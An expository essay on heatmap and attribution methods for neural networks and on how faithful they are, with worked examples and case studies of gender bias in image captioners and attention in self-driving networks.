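# Heatmaps that show a neural network using the wrong part of its input, and whether they can be trusted

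## What it means for a network to use the wrong part of its input, and how heatmaps are made

A heatmap is a picture or list that scores the parts of one input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, by their supposed importance to one output of a trained model. Researchers mostly make heatmaps for neural networks, whose millions of learned numbers don't directly show why an input led to an output. Heatmaps have revealed some models relying on the wrong part of their input. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used one to examine a Fisher vector classifier (an image model that is not a neural network) that scored well at recognising horses in a public photo collection. They found that it relied mainly on a source tag, a line of copyright text that happened to appear on horse pictures.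 When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the output switched from "car" to "horse".

That episode contains three separate facts. The map was hot on the corner of the picture. The output depended on the corner, which was established by the Ferrari picture and not by the map alone. And this dependence was a mistake, because a copyright line has nothing to do with being a horse. Writing about heatmaps often fails to separate these facts, so a sentence like "the network looked at the background" can mean any of them. Anyone can see where a map is hot, but finding out whether the output depends on that region takes an intervention, which means changing one part of the input or the network and measuring the change in the output. Whether the dependence is a mistake is a judgement about the task that no measurement on the network can settle.

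It can be hard to judge whether a network is using the wrong part of its input. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, and their heatmap marks pixels on the leaf as well as on the insect. Someone sorting holiday photographs would probably be happy for a network to use the leaf, but a museum sorting pinned specimens would not.

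### Shortcuts, and why test accuracy misses them

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the evidence the network is meant to use. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) instead defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. The difference is small, since the rule fails because its cue no longer predicts the label.

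In one toy example, each picture shows a star or a moon. In the training pictures, the stars are always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller, so they contain fewer white pixels. A network could therefore sort the training pictures correctly by at least three features, which are shape, the number of white pixels, and location. People expect a network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures favours shape over the other two.

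The usual way to check a trained network is to split the data at random, train on one part and measure accuracy on the other. A random split makes the two parts alike, so the stars in the test part also sit in the top right or bottom left, and a network that had learned only location would score 100%. All three rules give the same answer on every test picture, so no statistic computed from those answers can distinguish the rules. Real cues match the label less perfectly but cause the same problem. If a cue goes with the label in 95% of a collection, a network that uses only the cue will score about 95% on a random test split and appear to have learned the task.

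A test set can separate the rules if cue and label no longer go together in it, for instance if the stars and moons are in random positions. Researchers call such data out-of-distribution. But whoever builds the test must already have thought of the cue, and nobody had thought of copyright lines. Trying every possible variation of an image isn't feasible, as Lapuschkin and colleagues point out. Heatmaps are attractive mainly because they can reveal a cue that nobody had in mind, which researchers can then check with an intervention.

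### Faithful and plausible

A heatmap is faithful if it matches what the network's output depends on. It is plausible if it matches what a person would expect to matter, whether or not the network used it. These terms follow Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which defines them a little more broadly. There, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to humans. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that many papers do not distinguish the two.

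They also describe an imaginary system that answers questions about a text and shows a heatmap over the words. The map marks random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People make better decisions with these maps than without them, because marked punctuation warns them of a bad answer. Yet the marks have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer, so better decisions by users are not evidence that a heatmap is faithful. Asking people whether a map looks right is no better a test, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the map.

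Implausible heatmaps are often the useful ones for finding shortcuts, because a faithful map of a network that relies on a shortcut will highlight something that shouldn't matter. A method that always marked the main object would look convincing but hide every shortcut in the background. However, an implausible map doesn't prove that the network uses the wrong part of its input, because the method that drew the map may be at fault. Sundararajan and colleagues reported in 2017 that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished a misbehaving model from a misbehaving method, so they turned to mathematical requirements instead.

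Faithfulness comes in degrees. A heatmap reduces a long computation to one number per part of the input, so it has to leave things out. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that someone will find a counterexample to any method, and they would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs. They also point out that readers of heatmaps tend to assume, without noticing, that the parts of the input contribute independently. In "not good" the two words matter together, and a separate score for each describes that badly. Researchers still have no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) treats it as an open problem because researchers can only measure it through proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models.

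### Attention weights

Some networks compute attention weights as part of their own working, and a researcher only has to display them. The driving network of Jinkyu Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, is a typical case of what the field calls soft attention. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters across an image, turns each dashcam frame into a grid of regions and gives every region $i$ a feature vector $x_i$, a list of numbers that describes what is there. A small extra component gives each region a score $e_i$. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the network then adds up the feature vectors in those proportions:

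$$a_i = \frac{\exp(e_i)}{\sum_k \exp(e_k)}, \qquad y = \sum_i a_i x_i .$$

Later layers use $y$ and a memory of earlier frames to predict the car's acceleration and change of course. Spreading the weights $a_i$ back over the frame gives the attention map.

The scores $e_i$ come from comparing a query, which represents what the network is currently working on, with a key for each part of the input. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) gives the two common ways to compare them. Additive attention computes $w^\top \tanh(W_1 k_i + W_2 q)$, with learned $w$, $W_1$ and $W_2$. Dot-product attention computes $k_i \cdot q / \sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the length of the key. The resulting weights multiply a third set of vectors, the values. In the driving network, the regions' feature vectors serve as both keys and values, and the query is the network's internal state from the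 previous frame. Many text classifiers likewise contain a single attention step. Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain many, so they have no single attention map to show.

Jinkyu Kim and colleagues write that attention picks out regions that "potentially influence" the output. They are right to say "potentially", because a weight only sets how much of $x_i$ enters the sum. If $x_i$ holds nothing that the later layers respond to, even a large weight has no effect. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) stresses that attention weights reflect one point in the computation, by which time each vector may already have mixed in information from other parts of the input. A high weight at the fifth position of a sentence may therefore fall partly on information from other words.

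Under the softmax formula, areas outside the attended region can still affect the output, although Jinkyu Kim and colleagues say they cannot. Softmax never gives a region a weight of exactly zero. Each region's score also appears in the denominator of every other region's weight, so a region can change the output just by reducing the weight of the others.

### Attribution methods

An attribution method is a procedure for making a heatmap from a trained network. Below, $f(x)$ is the network's score for the class or word in question, and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the parts of the input.

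The simplest method is the input gradient,

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i},$$

which measures how fast the score changes when part $i$ changes by a tiny amount and everything else stays put. One backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses, gives the gradient for all parts at once. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early source for such maps in image classification, under the name of class saliency maps. Bastings and Filippova draw a useful line here between sensitivity and saliency. The gradient measures sensitivity, that is, what a change in part $i$ would do. To estimate what part $i$ adds at its present value, one multiplies the gradient by $x_i$, a method known as gradient×input. A network can be very sensitive to a part that at the moment adds nothing.

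The gradient with respect to an input can be zero even when that input has changed the output. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. (ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise.) The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient map leaves $x$ blank, although $x$ alone raised the output from 0 to 1.

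Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha .$$

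In the one-variable example, with a baseline of 0, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying 2 × ½ gives $x$ a score of 1, which is full credit. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. Software replaces the integral with a sum over between 20 and 300 steps.

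The drawback is that someone has to choose the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much this choice matters, using $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives each variable ½. From the baseline (1, 0), it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. Both results are correct because they measure the change from different baselines. In photographs, the effect of the baseline is easy to overlook. With a black baseline, a black pixel always scores zero, however the network uses it, because $x_i - x'_i$ is zero.

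Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works further inside the network. The last convolutional layer holds a stack of small grids $A^k$, called feature maps, each of which records where in the image some learned feature occurs. Features this deep in the network tend to correspond to things like object parts, and the grids still preserve rough position. The method takes the gradient of the class score $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map, averages it over the $Z$ cells of each map to get one weight per map, adds up the maps with those weights, and sets negative totals to zero:

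$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

The final ReLU removes evidence against the class, so a region that lowers the score looks the same as a region that has no effect on it. The map is also coarse. In VGG and AlexNet, two image networks of that period, it has 14 × 14 cells, which the software stretches over the photograph, so Grad-CAM shows blobs rather than outlines. Grad-CAM is convenient because $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, so one can make a map for a single word in a caption, such as "woman".

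Occlusion is the most direct of these methods. One covers a part of the input, runs the network again and records the drop in the score:

$$O_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without part } i).$$

Occlusion covers one part of the input at a time and measures how much the network's score falls. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) is an early source for the method on images, and it also works on words. It takes one run of the network per part, plus one for the intact input. Because occlusion changes the input, it comes closest to testing whether the output depends on a region. However, a photograph with a grey square in it may be unlike anything in the training data, and Bastings and Filippova warn that the score can fall for that reason alone. Occlusion also misses redundant evidence. If a picture carries two source tags and either one is enough for the network to answer "horse",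 covering one at a time doesn't change the output, so both tags score zero.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method behind the horse finding, works backwards from the output. It assigns the output neuron a relevance equal to $f(x)$ and then passes relevance down layer by layer, each neuron dividing what it received among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j .$$

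Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$, typically the activation of $i$ times the weight connecting them. If a neuron has relevance 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, it passes 4 back to the first and 2 to the second. Since every neuron passes back exactly the relevance it received, the total is the same in every layer, and the pixel scores sum to the output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$.

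That rule only requires the relevance scores to sum to $f(x)$, so a procedure that gave all of $f(x)$ to one arbitrary pixel would satisfy it too. Dividing relevance in proportion to contributions also produces very large values when the contributions nearly cancel. If they are 3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1, and the neuron passes back 30 times its own relevance to one input and −29 times to the other. Practical versions therefore either add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the sum only approximately right, or treat positive and negative contributions separately. Lapuschkin and colleagues use different rules for different layers and models, so "LRP" refers to a family of methods.

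LIME and SHAP use only the network's inputs and outputs. Both switch parts of the input on and off, usually words or patches of an image, and describe the output with a simple sum, $g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$, where $z_i$ is 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if not. LIME runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits the coefficients $\phi_i$ to the outputs by regression. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, so $\phi_i$ is the change in the score when part $i$ is added, averaged over every order in which the parts could be added one at a time. Calculating this exactly is generally impractical beyond about 20 parts, so software estimates it by sampling. Both methods require someone to choose what replaces an absent part. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method involves such choices, and that a heatmap should come with a statement of the choices behind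 it.

### A worked example

Suppose a network with soft attention scores a photograph of grass, a cow, and sky for "cow", treating each of the three as one region. The score is a weighted sum $s = \sum_i a_i v_i$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight on region $i$ and $v_i$ is the score the photograph would get if region $i$ had all the weight.

| Region | Attention weight | Value | Weight × value | Score after removing the region |
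|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| Cow | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2.33 |
| Sky | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.63 |

The score is 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7, and most of it comes from the grass. The cow adds nothing, even though it gets 70% of the attention and the attention map looks sensible.

If we now remove the cow from the softmax, its term drops out of the denominator and the remaining weights are rescaled to sum to one. The grass goes from 0.1 to ⅓ and the sky from 0.2 to ⅔, so the score becomes 5/3 + 2/3 = 2.33. The score more than triples even though the cow contributed nothing to it, because the cow's 70% of the weight now goes to regions that do contribute. A region's attention weight, its contribution and the effect of removing it are therefore three different quantities. The cow has the most attention, the grass contributes the most, and removing the cow changes the score the most.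 Removing the cow also raises the score, when a reader of the attention map would probably expect it to fall.

The attribution methods differ in the same way. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradient of the score with respect to the values is 0.1 for the grass, 0.7 for the cow and 0.2 for the sky, the same as the attention map. Gradient×input, LRP and Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero all give 0.5, 0 and 0.2. Occlusion with rescaling gives 0.48, −1.63 and 0.08. Shapley values, using the same removal rule and a score of zero when no region is present, are 2.15, −1.40 and −0.05. They add up to 0.7, as they should, but the sky's value is negative, while every other method here makes it positive.

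Even "removed" is ambiguous. If we blank the cow's value but leave its weight unchanged, the score stays at 0.7 and the cow appears not to matter. Covering the cow with a grey patch in the photograph is a different kind of removal, because the network would compute new features and weights for the patch.

Whether the network should be using the grass depends on what the network is for, which these numbers don't measure. A farmer counting cattle in one pasture might never notice the reliance on grass, but a system meant to spot cattle that have strayed onto a beach would fail.

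## Case studies of captioning and driving networks

Whether a cattle counter should use the grass depends on its job, but people mostly agree about which part of the picture should matter in captioning. An image captioner is a network that writes a sentence describing a photograph. If the sentence contains "man" or "woman", most people would want that word to depend on the person and not on the snowboard or the kitchen. In *Women Also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) investigated whether it does, retrained a captioner so that it would, and used heatmaps to check the result.

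The study used MSCOCO, a public set of photographs, each with five human-written captions. A photograph was labeled "woman" if at least one caption contained that word and none contained "man", and the reverse for "man". Under this rule, the training data had about three "man" photographs for every "woman" photograph. The captions are imperfect evidence of gender, because people sometimes write "man" about a snowboarder whose gender isn't visible. Captioning models trained on them also exaggerate the skew toward male words. Among captions that mention a person and a motorcycle, 40% of those written by humans use a male word, compared with 81% of those from an ordinary captioning model.

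The captioner was Show and Tell, a standard design of the time. Its convolutional network, Inception V3, turns the photograph into a list of features. These set the starting state of an LSTM, a recurrent network that produces the caption one word at a time, so each word depends on the photograph and the words before it. This design computes no attention weights, so any heatmap has to come from an attribution method.

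### Training with the person hidden

The retrained captioner, Equalizer, differs from the ordinary one in its training loss, the number that training tries to make small. Two terms are new. The Appearance Confusion Loss needs a second copy $I'$ of each picture, in which a patch of the picture's average colour covers the person. (MSCOCO comes with outlines of the people.) Wherever the human caption has "man" or "woman", this term is

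$$L_{AC} = \big|\,p(\text{woman}\mid I') - p(\text{man}\mid I')\,\big|,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to a word at that place in the sentence. The term is zero when the two words are equally likely. The Confident Loss uses the intact picture $I$. If the human caption has "woman", it is

$$L_{Con} = \frac{p(\text{man}\mid I)}{p(\text{woman}\mid I) + \epsilon},$$

and if the caption has "man", the two words change places. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose the network gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3 on a picture of a woman. The Confident Loss is then 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and moving probability from "man" to "person" would lower it further. Neither new term penalises neutral words, which matters for the results below. The full loss is $L = L_{CE} + 10\,L_{AC} + L_{Con}$, averaged over the training captions, where $L_{CE}$ is the usual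 loss for predicting each word of the human caption.

An error here means a caption with the wrong gender, not a neutral word such as "person". On the ordinary test pictures, Equalizer cut the error rate from the ordinary captioner's 12.83% to 7.02%. On a second test set, with 500 pictures of women and 500 of men, the rate fell from 19.30% to 8.10%. The ordinary captioner does worse on the balanced set because its mistakes fall mostly on women, who make up a larger share of that set. On the ordinary test pictures, it described 34.1% of the women with a male word and 4.2% of the men with a female one. For Equalizer, these figures were 13.0% and 4.6%.

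Some of this improvement comes from Equalizer using neutral words more often. It produced no gendered word for 36% of the men, compared with 21% for the ordinary captioner, and for 30% of the women, compared with 20%. It also labelled fewer men correctly, 59% against 75%. But neutral words can't explain all of the improvement, because among captions of women that do contain a gendered word, the ordinary captioner got 42% wrong and Equalizer 18%.

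### The pointing game

Hendricks and colleagues used the pointing game to test whether the word now depends on the person, since fewer errors alone don't show this. The pointing game measures how often the hottest point of a heatmap falls inside the correct region, which here is the outline of the person.

They gave each network the human caption and made two heatmaps for the word "man" or "woman" in it. The first was a Grad-CAM map from the last convolutional layer, with 8 × 8 cells. The second was an occlusion map with 10 × 10 cells, made by blacking out squares of 32 × 32 pixels one at a time and recording how much less likely the word became. They then stretched each map over the photograph and checked whether its hottest point lay on the person. A random point lands on the person about 21% of the time, because people fill about a fifth of the average picture.

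The table gives all figures in percent. The hit rates are for the balanced test set.

| Training | Error, ordinary test set | Error, balanced test set | Hits, Grad-CAM | Hits, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (Random point) | – | – | 21.0 | 21.3 |
| Ordinary captioner | 12.83 | 19.30 | 37.0 | 42.8 |
| Equal numbers of women and men | 12.85 | 18.30 | 35.8 | 45.3 |
| Extra weight on gender words | 13.56 | 16.30 | 39.9 | 49.8 |
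| Appearance Confusion Loss only | 12.38 | 17.40 | 40.4 | 47.8 |
| Confident Loss only | 7.57 | 10.10 | 43.8 | 51.1 |
| Equalizer (both losses) | 7.02 | 8.10 | 47.5 | 53.7 |

On both kinds of heatmap, Equalizer's hottest point lies on the person about 11 percentage points more often than the ordinary captioner's. It still misses the person in roughly half of the pictures.

The Confident Loss alone brought the balanced error down to 10.10%, which is a little surprising because it uses neither the outlines nor any other information about location. The Appearance Confusion Loss, which does use the outlines, only reached 17.40% by itself. The preprint of the paper, *Women also Snowboard* by Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), gives 13.90% for that version, still well above the error with the Confident Loss. Showing the network as many women as men during training made little difference. Hendricks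 and colleagues suspect that the imbalance persists within particular kinds of picture, such as those with umbrellas, and they consider it infeasible to balance every combination of words.

Hendricks and colleagues conclude from the pointing game that many of the gender errors happen because the network uses the wrong visual evidence. I think the table supports a weaker conclusion. It pools the pictures that a network captions correctly with those it gets wrong, so it can't show that the maps miss the person more often when the caption is wrong. The breakdown by gender doesn't support their conclusion either. The ordinary captioner's Grad-CAM maps hit the person slightly more often for women (39.8%) than for men (34.3%), although its error rate was eight times as high for women. The network may well fall back on "man" whenever the picture gives it too little evidence, which is right for every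 man, but then the hit rate doesn't explain the errors. Two of the training methods, extra weight on gender words and the Confident Loss alone, also have almost the same occlusion hit rate, but their balanced error rates are 16.30% and 10.10%.

The objects under the heatmap's hottest point are more informative. When that point missed the person, it fell more often on umbrellas, benches and suitcases for the word "woman", and on trucks, couches and pizzas for "man". For each kind of object, Hendricks and colleagues calculated how often the hottest point landed on it in pictures containing it, separately for women and men. The average gap between the two rates was 0.12 for the ordinary captioner and 0.08 for Equalizer. A list of these objects identifies cues that somebody could then remove from a picture, which is how heatmaps are supposed to help.

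### What an 8 × 8 map can establish

An 8 × 8 map of a single photograph establishes very little. On a picture 299 pixels wide, each cell is about 37 pixels across, so an umbrella handle and the hand around it can share a cell. Each cell also draws on a much larger area than the square where the software displays it, because every convolutional layer mixes in neighbouring positions. In a network as deep as Inception V3, this mixing reaches across the whole picture. In one published example, the ordinary captioner produced "man" for a woman walking a dog, and the Grad-CAM map highlighted the dog. The captioner may have relied on the dog, but the highlighted cell could also contain information about the snow or the woman.

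Occlusion avoids this problem because it changes actual pixels. However, each square covers only about 1% of the picture, and the evidence about a person is often redundant, so covering part of the face or clothes may barely change the output. The hottest point may then fall on a handbag that matters far less than the whole person, so occlusion could well understate how much the network uses people. Faults like these partly average out over a thousand pictures, and Equalizer ranks first and the Confident Loss alone second with both methods. The comparison between networks is therefore more trustworthy than any single map or the finding that about half of the hottest points miss the person.

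Burns and colleagues report a more direct test in a supplement. They covered the whole person in each test picture, as they had in training, and counted gendered captions. They argue that "man" and "woman" should then be about equally common. Equalizer produced male captions 1.98 times as often as female ones. The ratio was 2.87 with the Appearance Confusion Loss alone, 3.45 with the Confident Loss alone, and higher still for the other networks. So Equalizer still favoured "man" when no person was visible, even though it had been trained on such pictures with a loss that penalised unequal probabilities.

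A network that used surfboards and kitchens could produce this ratio, but so could one that ignored the scene and had only learned that "man" is the more common word. The patch also has the shape of the person, so the outline of a skirt or a characteristic pose remains visible. Separating these explanations would require changing the surroundings and keeping everything else fixed.

The supplement also breaks the errors down by object, and the benefit is uneven. Equalizer's error rate fell from 30.3% to 17.6% in pictures with umbrellas and from 27.7% to 18.1% in pictures of kitchens. It rose from 7.2% to 11.3% in pictures of baseball and from 7.3% to 8.1% in pictures with snowboards.

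### Later measurements of the same captioner

Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, tested the influence of surroundings by selecting 500 pictures of women and 500 of men from a standard MSCOCO test set, so that almost every kind of object appears about equally often with either. The captioners they tested had an average error rate of 7.7% on the standard set and 12.1% on the selected one. The selected set also has a larger share of women, on whom captioners make more errors anyway. This must account for part of the increase, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of the surroundings.

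Tang and colleagues also found that captioners with an attention component mistook women for men more often (22.6%) than captioners without one (15.8%). This is weak evidence that attention makes captioners worse, because the comparison covers only three networks with attention and two without. But it suggests that a component for selecting image regions won't reliably select the person without being directed to. Two other captioners, which received their image regions from a separate object detector, had an error rate of only 9.1% for women.

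Equalizer itself did less well in a re-evaluation by Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*. The error rate and the pointing game both concern one word of the caption, and they examined the rest. They deleted the gender words from captions and trained a classifier to guess the gender from what remained, for instance that somebody in a white dress is holding an umbrella. Their score is

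$$\text{LIC} = \text{LIC}_M - \text{LIC}_D .$$

Each part is a percentage that averages the classifier's confidence over a set of captions, counting wrong guesses as zero. $\text{LIC}_M$ uses the network's captions, and $\text{LIC}_D$ uses the human ones. If the captions gave no clue to gender, the classifier would be right half the time with a confidence of one half, and would score 25.

Human captions scored 39.5, so they already reveal a lot about gender. Captions from the baseline version of Show and Tell scored 46.7, and Equalizer's scored 51.3. LIC therefore rose from 7.2 to 11.8, the highest value among nine captioners, while the gender error fell from 12.9% to 7.7%. Hirota and colleagues found this increase in LIC with all three text encoders they tried in the classifier. *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning* (2023) reports another comparison in which the gender error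 fell from 14.6% to 7.8% and LIC rose from 1.4 to 6.8.

Hirota and colleagues suggest that once Equalizer has generated a gendered word, it tends to add words associated with that gender, even for things that aren't in the picture. This fits how the captioner works, since each word depends on the earlier ones, and a more definite "woman" can make "umbrella" more likely. The heatmap for "woman" could look perfect in such a caption because the error is in a later word that nobody mapped.

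How much worse Equalizer is overall isn't settled. In the same comparison, an older index based on how often words occur together improved from 6.07 to 5.08, while an index of how much objects bias gender words worsened from 2.08 to 3.05. Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) point out in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* that if a captioner mentions women with knives too often, LIC can't show whether the network adds the woman because of the knife or the knife because of the woman.

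Hirota and colleagues also covered parts of the pictures for two other captioners, SAT and the more recent OSCAR. For SAT, $\text{LIC}_M$ was 44.4 on intact pictures, 42.9 with the most gender-linked object hidden, 39.1 with the person hidden and 37.2 with both hidden. For OSCAR, it fell from 48.5 to 39.0 with both hidden. They conclude that objects contribute little and that the part of the network that generates the text is itself a major source of the bias. The first conclusion seems too strong to me, since they hid only one object per picture and left the rest of the scene, such as a ski slope or a kitchen, visible. On the second, human captions score about 39 on this scale, so the captions produced with both hidden are no more biased than human ones.

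Captioners newer than Show and Tell still have this problem. Nair and colleagues tested BLIP, a later design, on pictures in which they covered more and more of the person. Their attribution score, which they interpret as reliance on the background, rose from 66.8% on intact pictures to 74.8% with a box over the whole person. Their measure of bias from objects to gender words, on a scale from −100 to 100, rose from 10.0 to 33.4. These increases are to be expected, because when the person is covered, the network can use only the background. The figures for intact pictures are more worrying, because there the person is in full view. However, the 66.8% comes from an attribution map, so it is only as reliable as the method that produced the map.

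### Masking the regions that a driving network attends to

None of the captioning studies changed the particular regions that the heatmaps marked and then measured the effect on the word. Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, did this for a driving network as a routine step in making the map. They trained the network on about 16 hours of dashcam video to predict how sharply the human driver was turning. A five-layer convolutional network divides each frame into a grid of 10 × 20 regions, and an attention step gives each region a weight. Adding attention didn't reduce accuracy. On one dataset, the average steering error was between 2.44 and 2.56 degrees with attention, depending on a training setting, and 2.54 degrees for a network without attention that copied an earlier design.

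The attention maps were hot on lane markings, guardrails and the vehicles ahead, which is plausible. They were also hot on things like trees and bushes. Kim and Canny think this is how attention ought to behave. Road signs often stand among trees, so the network has to pass that part of the frame on before its later layers can establish whether there is a sign. They therefore treat the attention map as a list of candidates and remove the ones that make no difference. Their procedure, which they call causal filtering, works as follows:

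1. Enlarge the attention map to the size of the frame and blur it.
2. Scatter 500 points over the map at random, more densely where attention is high. Do this over a run of consecutive frames, with time as a third dimension.
3. Group the points with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points in dense areas and discards isolated ones. Each group is a "blob".
4. Draw a convex outline around each blob in each frame, and set all the pixels inside it to zero.
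5. Run the network on the altered frame. If its steering prediction gets no worse, delete the blob from the map.

Of the blobs that the attention maps highlighted, 62% on one dataset and 58% on another had no effect on the steering when the filter removed them. These figures are the most useful in these driving studies because they come from intervening on the regions the maps highlighted.

The exact percentages depend on choices that the paper leaves partly open. Kim and Canny don't give a cut-off for how large an effect has to be. Their introduction describes setting a blob's attention weights to zero, while their method section describes blacking out its pixels, and the cow example above showed that different kinds of removal can give different results. In the method section, they also measure the loss of accuracy rather than the change in output, which could hide a shortcut. If the network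 steers towards a shadow but steers better without it, a filter that keeps only the blobs whose removal hurts accuracy would delete the shadow from the map.

Like occlusion, causal filtering also has trouble with redundant evidence and unfamiliar patches. For example, if the left and right lane markings are each enough to keep the car straight, both would look spurious. The filter also tests only regions that the network attends to, so it can't find causes elsewhere in the image.

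### Why an attended region need not be a cause

In Kim and Canny's network, a region can get a large attention weight and have no effect. Most soft attention adds up the weighted feature vectors of all regions, but Kim and Canny place the 200 weighted vectors side by side, so each region keeps its own slot in a list of 12,800 numbers. They found that this made the predictions more accurate. It also allows later layers to ignore a slot, whatever its attention weight. Later experiments tested attention weights more generally, mostly on text.

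How much of the frame looks hot is also partly a decision made in training. Kim and Canny used a penalty that encourages the network to attend to more of the scene over time, and a stronger penalty gave wider maps. This probably produces more blobs, and perhaps more spurious ones. A year later, Jinkyu Kim and colleagues pushed in the opposite direction. For each frame, the training loss of their controller, the part of the system that drives, adds up the squared errors in acceleration and course and a penalty of $\lambda_c$ times the entropy of the attention map,

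$$H = \sum_i a_i \log \frac{1}{a_i},$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight of region $i$. The entropy is large when attention is spread evenly and zero when a single region has all of it, and $\lambda_c$ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger $\lambda_c$ therefore produces maps with a few small hot spots, which people find easier to read.

The penalty that produces such maps reduces accuracy when it is large. Without it, the average error was 2.29 m/s² for acceleration and 6.06 degrees for course. The errors barely changed with $\lambda_c = 10$, but they rose to 2.68 and 6.17 with $\lambda_c = 100$, and to 5.02 and 6.94 with $\lambda_c = 1000$, more than doubling the acceleration error. A tidy map therefore shows a different network that drives somewhat worse, rather than a clearer view of the original, and nothing guarantees that its few hot spots are causes. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues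 acknowledge that unfiltered regions may have no causal effect, and they left causal filtering to future work.

### What the map leaves out

The attention map covers only the camera image, but the controller also receives measurements of the car's own motion, such as its speed and course, which never pass through the attention step. These measurements seem to matter a great deal. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues compared networks that see a single frame with networks that get the last four frames and the motion measurements. In the design without attention, the additional inputs reduced the course error from 12.1 to 6.74 degrees, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the extra frames from that of the measurements. If the car is already braking and the network predicts that it will go on braking, the map may highlight a traffic light that contributed almost nothing, because it can't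 show the influence of the motion measurements.

The controller's memory of earlier frames causes the same difficulty, since something that left the picture a second ago can still affect the output.

Kim and Bansal (2020), in *Attentional Bottleneck*, warn that when a model also receives the whole scene by a route that bypasses attention, its attention may no longer represent the causes of its behaviour. They worked at Waymo, a self-driving car company, on a network whose input is a drawn overhead view with the road map, traffic lights and nearby vehicles in separate layers. Ordinary attention gave vague maps on this network and made its predictions less accurate. Kim and Bansal instead compressed the attended information into one short vector, which has room only for what the network needs. This made the maps much sparser and the predictions slightly more accurate than the original network's.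 But road layout was hard to compress, so they let it reach the later layers directly. Their maps can pick out a particular vehicle, and a vehicle's absence from the map is better evidence that the network ignored it than the absence of a bend in the road, because the network can use the bend without attending to it.

### A driving network that gives reasons

Jinkyu Kim and colleagues went beyond heatmaps and trained a second network to put the controller's reasons into words, as in "the car slows down because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red". For training data, they paid people to watch 6,984 dashcam videos, about 77 hours of footage, and describe what the driver did and why, as a driving instructor would. The paper acknowledges that nobody can write down a neural network's true reasons, so the text generator learned from onlookers' guesses about the reasons of human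 drivers.

To connect the text with the controller, they tried two kinds of alignment. In strong alignment, the text generator has no attention of its own over the image and works from the regions as the controller weighted them. In weak alignment, it computes its own weights $\alpha^j$, and a penalty pulls them towards the controller's weights $\alpha^c$:

$$L_a = \lambda_a \sum_t \sum_i \alpha^c_{t,i}\,\big(\log \alpha^c_{t,i} - \log \alpha^j_{t,i}\big).$$

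The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. It is zero when the two maps are the same, and it grows quickly when the generator gives little weight to a region that the controller weights heavily. For comparison, a third version had its own attention and no penalty. Jinkyu Kim and colleagues call its output rationalisation, since nothing ties it to the regions the controller attends to. All three versions receive the controller's predicted acceleration and change of course, so each has information about what the car is about to do.

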